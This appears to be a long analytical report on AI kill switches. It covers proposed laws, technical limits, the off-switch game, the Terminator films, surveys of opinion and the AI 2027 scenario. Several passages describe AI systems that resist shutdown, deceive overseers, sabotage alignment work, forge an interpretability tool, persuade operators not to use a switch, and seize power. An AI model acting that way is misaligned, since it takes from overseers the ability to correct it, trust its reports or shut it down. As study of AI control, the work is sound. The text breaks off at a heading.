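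A company can most easily stop a model that runs only on its own servers. The model is a large file of numbers, known as weights, which does nothing until computers load it and apply it to a request. The operator can refuse new requests, end the running processes, cut the network connection or turn off the power. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes this as denying the agent the computing power it needs. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as saying that a local switch is "probably technically trivial". The weights survive a shutdown, and the House bill would require the company to preserve them. Preserving them helps investigators but also means that somebody could restart the system.

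Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building the kill switch into the chips. Each chip in a data centre would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working without it. A broken connection would therefore stop the system, whereas with an ordinary remote switch the system would keep running. However, a fault at the source of the messages, or an attack on it, could halt every data centre that relies on them.

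In the two harder of the three levels Abbass distinguishes, an agent has permission to act on other machines, so stopping the model is only the first step. If an agent manages a firm's email, payments and cloud storage, for example, a payment it has already ordered may still go through after its operator stops the model, and a program it installed elsewhere may keep running. People then have to revoke its passwords and access keys, work out what it changed and undo the damage. Some of the machines will belong to firms that have never dealt with the AI company. Hugging Face was in that position in July, and it had not given the agents permission to act on its machines.

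Copies make the task even harder. Papernot imagines someone using AI to spread a computer worm, and says that defenders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, device by device. If they had a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all of them would be about 37% for 100 copies (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.004% for 1,000. Any remaining copy could start spreading again. A large AI model can run in fewer places than a worm because it needs a great deal of specialised hardware, but a worm that the model has written can keep running after the model has stopped.

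Vermeer calls a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". He has studied the idea of using AI agents to find and disrupt a rogue system, which is far more speculative than unplugging a cable. He thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

The last difficulty would remain even if the switch worked perfectly. When hospitals, businesses and public offices depend on an AI system, taking away its computing power also stops its legitimate work. Papernot expects the costs to be "enormous". Bowman and Poole face the same problem with HAL. The House bill's sponsors tried to address it by listing a backup system or an earlier version among the measures. A backup helps only if somebody has kept it ready, and companies have little commercial reason to maintain an old system at full scale for an emergency that may never come.

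### The people at the switch

Some critics object to the phrase "kill switch" itself. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is reductive to boil such a web of connected technologies down to one switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks such actions are hopeless unless companies decide beforehand how they will respond. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, worries that the debate feeds the misleading idea that the greatest danger is AI developing a will of its own. He sees a more concrete danger in people's growing dependence on AI.

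The kill switch metaphor draws attention to the machine and the switch and leaves out the people who gave the agent its permissions, connected it to a hospital, or kept it running because stopping would have cost too much. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even where one is trivial to build, since a shutdown brings competitive and operational costs. Nitzberg adds that people would have to decide when to use it, perhaps before they had all the information.

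This criticism applies more to the slogan than to the legislation. Lieu and Moran name the official who decides, the company that must act, and the fine if it refuses. A government order also addresses part of Vermeer's worry, because it takes the decision away from the party that would lose money. It does less to address Nitzberg's, because an official who wrongly shuts down a service that millions of people use will have a hard time explaining it, so officials also have reasons to wait for more evidence.

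Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, has a more radical objection. "I don't think it'll work in the long run," he told CNN in remarks that Business Today repeats. He expects a superintelligence to be so much better than people at persuasion that it could talk those in charge of the switch out of using it. Better engineering would not prevent this, because even Nitzberg's chips obey whoever sends the messages. HAL pleads with Bowman only when it is too late, but a more capable system would presumably start earlier. It might not have to lie, because it could make itself so useful that nobody wanted to turn it off.

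A law could provide a partial defence by requiring several people to agree before a suspect system keeps running, or by barring the people who make that decision from talking to it. These measures would help against a system somewhat more persuasive than a good lawyer. Nobody has encountered a superintelligence, so it is a guess whether they would help against one, and Hinton's claim that nothing would is also a guess.

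Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objects for nearly the opposite reason. He told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and that the discussion shows how "nontechnical" various people are. He would rather make monitoring mandatory. Even if Gates is right that a switch is unnecessary for now and Hinton is right that it will be useless later, there could be a period in between when a switch is needed and works, though nobody knows how long it would last.

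### The off-switch game

Hinton's objection assumes that the machine has a goal of staying on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to let a person turn it off. In their model, the machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

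Take an action that is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2. The machine doesn't know which it will be, but the person does. The three choices are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is the best choice because the person permits the action when it is good and uses the switch when it is bad. It is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person prevents a 20% chance of losing 20. In general, if *U* is the unknown worth of the action, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). As long as the person judges correctly, this is never less than the better of the other two choices. A machine built this way has no reason to disable its switch and a good reason to protect it.

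The result depends on the machine's doubt. If it is certain that the action is good, its expected payoff is 10 whether it acts or waits, so waiting for the person's decision adds nothing to that payoff. A machine that is certain of a mistaken aim has just as little reason to wait.

The result also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20), which simplifies to 8 − 12*e*. With an error rate of 10% that is 6.8, still well above 4. At one in three it is exactly 4, and beyond that the machine serves the person better by ignoring them. The more confident the machine is, the fewer errors it takes:

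| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Few people could make difficult decisions with an error rate below 2%. An engineer who wants the switch to stay usable therefore has to keep the machine unsure of its aims. This complicates Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the machine's purpose, because in the game the machine is safer when it is unsure that people chose the right one.

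The same numbers can be applied to Hinton's persuasive machine. If it can talk the person into approving everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as if there were no switch. A machine that shares the person's interests would not want that, since it would give up half the value. But suppose the machine has its own aim and gains 10 whenever the action happens, whatever it does to the person. If it waits honestly, it can expect 8, because the person will stop it one time in five. If it persuades the person, it can expect 10. The game therefore moves the disagreement back to alignment rather than refuting Hinton, because it assumes that the machine already wants the right thing. Engineers cannot take that for granted, since some present-day models have tried to avoid being shut down in tests.

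### One safeguard among several

The best case for a kill switch does not depend on the switch being enough by itself. Wiener asked for both a switch and the information people need to know when to use it, and a law that provides only the switch leaves out that information. Kahana and Baker both want better monitoring to catch incidents before they grow. Gates wants this too, although he presents it as an alternative to a switch. Monitoring and a switch are more useful together, since people who had only monitoring could detect a disaster but not stop it.

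The California proposals combine testing by independent auditors throughout a model's development, faster incident reporting by companies, and a shutdown order for emergencies. In Congress, Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer have introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for identifying AI agents, tracing who built and runs them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. These guidelines would matter most where shutting down one company's servers is not enough.

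Thierer mainly worries that a mandate could make companies less careful. He expects them to do only what the mandate requires when they might otherwise have competed on safety, and he calls the result "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also thinks the government is more likely to misuse the power than to use it in time to stop an attack. The danger of a false baseline is real if a company can comply by describing its switch in a document, but smaller if it has to show that the switch works, as California's experts recommend. Rehearsals would also reveal which hospitals and businesses had no backup. Safeguards against misuse involve a harder choice, because the system may still be running while a court reviews an order, and both proposals favour acting first.

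Someone who agrees with Hinton can still support all of this for the systems that exist now. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence because many knowledgeable people say that nobody could control it. A legislator could consistently vote for both his ban and Lieu's bill, since the switch would be for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face and the ban would be for a machine that could persuade people not to use the switch.

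## The Terminator films and what fiction does to opinion

In the backstory to James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the American military hands its defences to a computer system called Skynet, which learns at an astonishing rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, and Russia fires back. The survivors call that date Judgment Day and spend decades fighting Skynet's robots.

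The Conversation compared this story with real research on autonomous systems and suggested that Skynet may have reacted exactly as it should have, if its makers had set it up to defend against all attacks. A machine that is certain of such a goal will treat an operator trying to switch it off as an attacker. Similarly, a machine in the off-switch game that has no doubt about its aims has no reason to wait for a person's decision.

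The heroes do better because they start earlier. Skynet sends a shape-shifting robot back to 1995 to kill John Connor, the boy who will grow up to lead the human resistance. The resistance sends a reprogrammed Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, to protect him. John's mother, Sarah, learns from this Terminator that Miles Dyson, an engineer at the company Cyberdyne, is developing the processor on which Skynet will depend. She goes to his house to kill him but can't do it, even though, as Cameron told The Ringer (2021), she had "6 billion lives on one side of her conscience". She doesn't need to kill him, because when Dyson hears what his work will lead to, he helps the Connors break into his laboratory and blow it up. He dies there. The reprogrammed Terminator then asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel, because somebody could use its parts to build Skynet.

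This is position 5, that catastrophe can be averted only by not building the machine, and the film makes it about as easy to carry out as possible. The Connors have a witness from the future who can name the engineer and the date, which is the kind of information Wiener's operator lacked. Dyson has also been copying a chip left over from the Terminator of the first film (1984), so all the dangerous knowledge is in one place. Real AI companies learn from published research and from one another, so the others would still have the knowledge if one laboratory were blown up.

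Cameron started from near-fatalism. In Syd Field's *James Cameron Terminator 2*, an interview about the script, he described a world in which "everything has already been written". He then asked himself what would happen if someone could grab a line of history, like a rope stretched between two points, pull it slightly aside and cut it. The protector would then remember a future that would never exist.

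### The ending that Cameron dropped

Cameron filmed an alternate ending to *Terminator 2* in which the war never happens. About thirty years after the war was due to begin, Sarah, now an old woman, watches John, now a senator, push his daughter on a swing. SlashFilm's *The Terminator 2 Alternate Ending That Would've Killed The Franchise* quotes her recollection that 29 August 1997 "came and went" and that "nothing much happened".

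William Wisher, who wrote the script with Cameron, explained in Cranswick's *Exclusive Interview* (2017) why cinemas never showed the scene. A preview audience didn't much like it. Cameron then called him and suggested putting a voice-over on spare road footage they had shot for the drive to Cyberdyne. They wrote the words in about a night and cut them to fit the footage. In the released film, Sarah speaks of an unknown future that she faces with hope for the first time.

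Wisher came to prefer this version because he found the playground "almost a little too happy" and liked the suggestion that the heroes had won a round and would have to stay vigilant. "I think sometimes adversity makes better drama," he said. SlashFilm adds a commercial motive, that the happy ending would have left little room for sequels, but this is the article's own guess. SlashFilm's *Why James Cameron Came Back To The Terminator Franchise* undercuts that guess by describing *Terminator 2* as a film that Cameron designed to be sequel-proof. Cameron did say that he was ready to direct a third film, but only in 1995, four years after he had made the cut. Wisher's account is better because he took part in the change, and its most reliable part is the preview. He was looking back after 26 years, though, and his remark about happiness is partly hindsight.

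The preview may have gone poorly because viewers disliked the pace of the scene or the sight of Sarah as a grandmother, not because they found lasting safety implausible. Schwarzenegger recalled in The Ringer, while discussing the protector's farewell in the steel mill, that a test audience loved the ending and found it touching. So viewers didn't object to victory itself, though perhaps they wanted it to require a sacrifice.

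Nobody builds Skynet in either version, but only the playground ending presents the danger as over for good. The road ending better fits position 5 as people hold it today. If safety depends on nobody building a certain machine, people have to keep from building it every year, and there is no date after which they could say, like the grandmother in the playground, that nothing much had happened.

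### An inevitable war and a second machine

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), which Jonathan Mostow directed without Cameron, reopened the question of whether the war can be averted. The date of the war has passed quietly, and John Connor is an adult in hiding. In a line quoted on TV Tropes, a new protector, again played by Schwarzenegger, tells him, "You only postponed it. Judgment Day is inevitable."

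John and his future wife, Kate Brewster, race to a mountain bunker, expecting to destroy Skynet's core. They find an old fallout shelter for officials. There was never a core, and Kate's father, a general, sent them there to save their lives. Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* explains that Skynet is software running on thousands of computers around the world and concludes that this makes the war unavoidable. The missiles launch while John and Kate listen to the radio.

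The plot doesn't fully support that conclusion. Skynet has no core, so nobody can switch it off that evening, which is the problem Papernot described with a computer worm. But that doesn't explain why anyone had to build Skynet or connect it to the missiles. General Brewster connects it that same day, under pressure from his superiors, to clear a virus from the military's networks, and he doesn't know that Skynet made the virus. A more suspicious general might have refused. The only evidence that the war is inevitable comes from a robot sent from a future in which it happened, and the Connors have already changed one such future, since the war comes years late. People who hold position 4 would value those years, because they want a slower pace to gain time for safety work.

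The protector also calls only the war inevitable. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet sent its first assassin back because the human resistance had beaten it. Billions die, but the survivors regain control of the future, so this is not an AI catastrophe, which would have to be permanent. *Terminator 3* ends with John taking command of the people who are left. A retrospective article, *'Terminator 3'*, notes that the second film was about stopping Judgment Day and the third is about surviving it. Mostow is fatalistic about the disaster but much more hopeful about humanity, a combination of views that hardly anyone holds about superintelligence.

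Tim Miller's *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores *Terminator 3* and continues from the second film. Cameron produced it, but he said in Den of Geek's *How James Cameron Came Back for Terminator* that the idea of a direct sequel came from David Ellison of the production company Skydance. In this film the Connors really did defeat Skynet, but a Terminator it had already sent back in time kills John. Some decades later, an AI called Legion, which people built for cyberwarfare, starts wiping out humanity instead.

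Sarah stopped one builder, but everyone else still had their reasons to build. This is a more serious objection to the plan in *Terminator 2* than a robot's claim that the war is inevitable, and it resembles the British objection to a purely national kill switch. It doesn't justify fatalism, though, because nobody in the film tries to get all the possible builders to agree.

Schwarzenegger, who had spoken the line about inevitability, still took the second film's view in 2021, telling The Ringer that "there is no fate but what we make for ourselves" and that people are in charge. Cameron said the film had become more relevant because people now had to deal with AI, which in 1991 had been a fantasy like HAL.

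### Which answers make a good film

Mostow and Miller changed the answer that Cameron had given, but none of the three directors let an operator unplug Skynet, and none left the characters with nothing to do. Wisher's remark about adversity suggests why, although he was talking about one ending, and applying it more generally is an inference. The story would be over too soon if the operators could switch the machine off in the tenth minute, and the characters would have no decisions to make if nothing anyone did could matter. A writer who needs two hours of struggle will therefore look for a catastrophe that people can only just avert. This favours the middle of the scale over both ends. Within the middle, it favours remedies that a few brave people can carry out over safety research and treaties, which take years and mostly involve meetings.

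*Terminator 3* supports this inference more than its famous line suggests. John and Kate spend most of the first half of the film running from a new assassin. When the protector tells them that the war is due that day, they set out to stop Skynet. The audience has reason to hope they will succeed, because neither of them knows that the mountain is only a place to hide. Mostow sustains the suspense of a preventable war from then until the defeat in the last few minutes, whereas Fredric Brown's story, which gives its characters no chance at all, is only a page long.

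Some stories don't fit this inference. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a home computer with a small fault starts telling people how to commit murders and rob banks. Nobody dares to switch off the network because the whole economy runs on it, but a repairman works out which machine is to blame and unplugs it. The shutdown itself is easy, but finding the right machine is enough for a story. A film can also have a plot when doom is certain. In Stanley Kramer's *On the Beach* (1959), Australians wait for fallout from a nuclear war to reach them, and in Lars von Trier's *Melancholia* (2011) a planet is about to hit the Earth. Neither film is about AI, but the characters in both can still say goodbye, quarrel, or refuse to believe what is coming. *Colossus* also ends in defeat, after several attempts to stop the computer that might have worked. So the inference holds best for action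 films, in which doing something means fighting.

An alternative explanation for the series is money. A studio can sell another Terminator film only if the danger comes back, which would explain both the postponed war and Legion without reference to drama. Films without sequels could help test the two explanations. If drama is the reason, the catastrophe in those films should also be narrowly preventable, whereas if sequels are the reason, their makers should be free to end with lasting safety or lasting defeat. A handful of well-known films isn't enough for this test, since anyone can pick examples that suit their theory.

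Catalogues of AI stories ought to help, because their compilers did not choose the stories to make a point about preventability. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a review carried out with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, drew on discussions about how AI appears in the English-speaking West, especially Britain. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) reports that Western stories mostly feature hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often features a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. Japanese writers have kept audiences interested in intelligent machines that threaten nobody, so the needs of plot can't be why Western writers choose a threat. At most, those needs explain what happens to the threat once a writer has chosen it.

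Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted Western stories differently in a 2019 article, pairing four hopes with four fears. They paired the hope of living forever with the fear of becoming inhuman, ease with obsolescence, gratification with alienation from other people, and dominance over enemies with an uprising by the machines. All the Terminator films fall under uprising, whether the uprising succeeds or fails, because the scheme groups stories by what people want and fear.

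Researchers could use computers to count stories by outcome if somebody recorded the outcomes. Online databases already tag films by subject. Theme Ontology's entry for *Terminator 3* lists 19 themes, with "AI risk to civilization" among the 12 major ones. To test the inference about drama, a researcher could take every story with that tag and record whether the characters avert the catastrophe, how late they do it, and whether an individual or an institution does it. If the inference is right, the characters in most of these stories should succeed, late and without much help from institutions. It would count against the inference if early success or hopeless defeat were just as common.

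### What audiences take from the films

Even if films favour narrow escapes, viewers may not expect the same of real AI. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested the related idea that science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons, which select targets without human input. They published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

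They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about such weapons and about which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Only the keenest science fiction fans were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first.

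Young and Carpenter call this a "strong effect" among fans. Part of it is only a correlation, because they controlled the order and wording of the questions but not how many films people had watched. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones, or some other trait may lead people both to like science fiction and to oppose new weapons. The extra opposition among fans who had just answered the film questions is better evidence that the films influence opinion. But it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are larger, and it measures only the effect of being reminded of films seen long before.

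The lack of an effect in the whole sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reading a list of titles is a much milder experience than watching a playground full of children burn in Terminator 2: Judgment Day. The researchers also could not compare Americans who knew about killer robots with Americans who didn't, because jokes, memes and stock photographs have made the Terminator familiar to people who never saw the films. If the series had changed everyone's opinion a little by 1990, this kind of survey would not detect it.

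Respondents who explained their views in their own words rarely mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical objections. Carpenter concluded elsewhere that people fear killer robots because the robots are frightening, whatever anyone calls them, and that campaigners are channelling the fear more than creating it. She did think that the label affected how the press covered the campaign. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events to study how science fiction affects policy-making. This approach is sensible because a film that changed the minds of a few treaty negotiators could matter a great deal without showing up in a poll. Bruce Reed's story about President Biden at Camp David describes this kind of influence, though the evidence there was much thinner.

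*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population, in which opinion of AI looked anxious. The 85% who had heard of AI answered questions about eight stories, one for each of the hopes and fears Cave and Dihal had identified. They rated their feelings and expectations from 1 to 10, and the table counts only answers near either end of the scale.

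| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in jobs and relationships (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| AI strengthens the military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| People prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
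| AI medicine lets people live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The uprising story was familiar, and more respondents thought it likely than unlikely (30% against 16%). But the question mentioned only computers becoming more powerful than people, not war or loss of control, so those who thought it likely were not necessarily predicting a catastrophe. Familiarity and belief did not simply go together, since more people expected AI to strengthen the military than had heard that it might, but fewer expected the uprising than had heard of it.

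A survey question closer to preventability was whether people felt able to influence how AI develops, and 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could. Some gave fatalistic reasons, such as that technology will advance whatever anyone does, or that governments are too weak to restrain the people building it. Others said they were too old, knew too little, or would never be asked. Someone who doubts their own influence for these personal reasons could still think that a government or a treaty might work.

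This sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight stories people had heard. This is weak evidence against the idea that stories about machines taking over teach people to feel helpless, because having heard of a story is a poor measure of how deeply someone has absorbed it. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, six of them naming Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues considered this too few to draw any conclusion from. People also can't always say where an impression came from, so someone who didn't mention a film may still have got their idea of AI from it.

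An experiment with whole films can avoid some of these problems. Psychologists have shown one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role and another group a different film, and the first group had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterwards. Because the researchers decided who watched which film, we can say the film caused the difference. But someone can understand robots better without changing their mind about whether people could stop a dangerous one.

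*Terminator 2* is well suited to an experiment on whether fiction changes opinion, because Cameron filmed two endings. A researcher could show one group the film with the playground ending and another the same film with the dark road ending, then ask both whether people could prevent an AI catastrophe. A third group could watch *Terminator 3*. The researcher would have to ask again some weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

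### Terminator pictures in the news

People who never watch the Terminator films still see the robot in the news. Young and Carpenter noticed that journalists had illustrated articles about a possible United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons with Terminator pictures. Publishers use such pictures even with articles about the problem. Gaskell (2019) reported on the Royal Society review and hoped for a slightly more realistic story about AI, but the article appeared under a picture adapted from *Terminator 3*.

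Researchers object mainly to the depiction of AI as a robot. In the British survey, a quarter of the people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues consider this less accurate than picturing a thinking computer, because many robots are not intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They worry that it makes people think about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms, which are already doing harm. They partly blame film and fiction for the confusion, which is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people where they got the idea.

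The Royal Society wants more varied portrayals of AI to secure public confidence in what it could do, which is a different aim from accuracy. If AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares think, a more accurate picture would lower public confidence, even without Terminator-style robots. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) describes a more ambitious hope that better stories will influence AI research, and even the language and data that go into AI systems, making darker futures less likely.

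The pictures also give an odd idea of whether an AI catastrophe can be prevented, although this is an inference from the films and not a finding from a study of readers. The metal soldier belongs to the war after Judgment Day, when it is too late to prevent Skynet and people can only fight. It also has a body that people can shoot, unlike the software on thousands of computers that John Connor finds he can't attack. In *Terminator 2*, people prevent the war in Dyson's living room, where the engineer listens to the evidence and agrees to stop his work, but that scene would be hard to use as a picture of AI.

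## AI 2027, a scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025, forecasts how a company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the scenario, a committee of ten votes on a decision similar to the one Miles Dyson faces in *Terminator 2*, when he hears what his work will lead to and agrees to stop. The scenario has one ending for each result of the vote. In one, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, humans keep control of their AI, but only a few people hold that control.

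Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a shorter and fairly successful AI scenario in 2021. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group, joined them later that year, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. He said in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he was a part-time volunteer.

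AI 2027 was written one period at a time. After each period, its writers asked what would happen next, and they continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and comments from more than 100 people informed the result.

### The evidence against Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means it improves its algorithms as much in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of it comes from adding computing power, which grows at its usual rate. At a multiplier of 10, the total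 is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, close to the scenario's figure of about 5.

Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which keeps a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Where researchers couldn't check the answers, the training rewarded claims that merely looked honest. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it will deceive OpenBrain to achieve them.

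In *AI 2027*, the company has two main pieces of evidence against Agent-4. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the copies had apparently been devoting some of their ability to sabotaging the work. Probes that read the model's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover in copies with no reason to have them. But these probes often give false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation.

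In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to The New York Times, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The committee has an off switch, because officials agreed in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but like Wiener's operator it lacks clear information that it is time to use it.

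### The committee votes to continue

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. In November Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives the committee reassuring evidence, including a fake mind-reading tool that passes every test but always reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. China's leader, whose own researchers have frightened him, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. The American president turns him down because America is winning.

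In December 2027, people could probably still shut Agent-5 down if it tried to seize power openly, so it makes itself useful instead. Officials talk to it for hours every day and would miss it as they would a best friend. Hinton raises much the same objection to kill switches. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that December was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

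The rest of this ending takes more than two years. The United States and China let their AIs run special economic zones, where robots build factories that build more robots. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace and agree to merge into a single successor. The successor is a compromise between two misaligned systems, though people believe it will serve everyone. In mid-2030 it needs the land that people live on, so it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

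Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that the AI waits so long because it loses little by waiting and can first make sure that it can survive without people. He is less sure that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and puts the chance below 50%. Several of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. Even if the AI spared people, it would have permanently taken away their power over the future, so the catastrophe in this ending really happens at the end of 2027, while the economy is booming and most people are in a good mood.

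### The committee votes to slow down

In the other ending, only two of the ten members vote differently, which makes the result 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate older copies and ask each one the same questions about its work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. Their lies give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

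The researchers then return to an older design to build Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can't plot for long without being caught. It is also much weaker, with a multiplier of 20 against 70 for Agent-4. The researchers compare what they wanted with what they read in its reasoning, and this helps them find a training method that produces the right aims. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. It helps them design and check Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April.

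OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent by being cautious. To compensate, the president uses emergency powers to close the rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. China's AI is misaligned and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal at the Chinese government's expense. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House and, being stronger, gets a deal mostly on its own terms. Within a few years, robots do nearly all the work and people begin to settle the solar system.

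By then the committee consists of ten to twenty executives and officials, and it controls the AI. *AI 2027* leaves open whether its members give up that power or keep it indefinitely. They might share it because some of them believe in democracy, or because a member exposes a plot to Congress. If they kept it, most people would lose their say over the future. This report's definition of an AI catastrophe does not settle whether this would count, because it refers to humanity's power and some humans would still have theirs.

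### What has to go right

The table compares what each ending assumes about prevention.

| Requirement | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops Agent-4 in time | The committee votes to continue in October 2027, and the last chance passes in December | The committee votes to slow down in October 2027, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down |
| Researchers can tell what the AI is aiming at | Quick fixes only remove the warning signs | Safer-1 reasons in English that people can read |
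| Training produces the intended aims | Agent-4 aligns its successor to itself | A new training method works within about three months |
| Rivals don't force the pace | The president refuses a treaty with China | American rivals give way, and China stays behind |
| Those in charge share their power | The AI takes it from them | Left open |

A different vote would therefore not have been enough in the race ending. The researchers would also have needed to solve alignment within a few months, so the second ending is an optimistic form of position 4, which holds that averting a catastrophe requires a large effort and a slower pace.

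The authors considered the race ending more likely. They think the committee in the slowdown ending is right to slow down, but they don't recommend the rest of that ending, and they admit that it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They included it to show what success might look like, and because a single ending would have made them seem too confident. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find political events that would plausibly give the researchers enough time. Their failure is some evidence that finding enough time is the hard part, though a small team may have missed a way to do it.

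A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was harsher. The review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, praises the scenario but calls the race the only realistic path in it, and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Agent-4's capture is one place where the story depends on luck. A system that can outthink every AI researcher might be expected to win over two worried committee members, or at least to prepare its copies for questioning. Its failure to do either makes sense only if its abilities are very uneven.

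*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work from the AI Futures Project, also makes a slowdown by one company look less promising. It gives OpenBrain two competitors only one month behind, because the real industry looked like that at the start of 2026. A company with a one-month lead can't spend three months fixing its AI without falling behind.

In July 2026 the team published the plan it recommends. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a deal among the major powers, with a slowdown that the United States and China can verify. Larsen wants the development that *AI 2027* fits into one year to take perhaps a decade. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes to a podcast episode, the team thinks inspection is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres. The team puts the chance that something like this plan happens at 5–20%,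 and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures give a chance of about 4–17% that the plan is adopted and works. The team is thus much more pessimistic about whether governments will adopt such a plan than about whether it would work.

### Which ending received the attention

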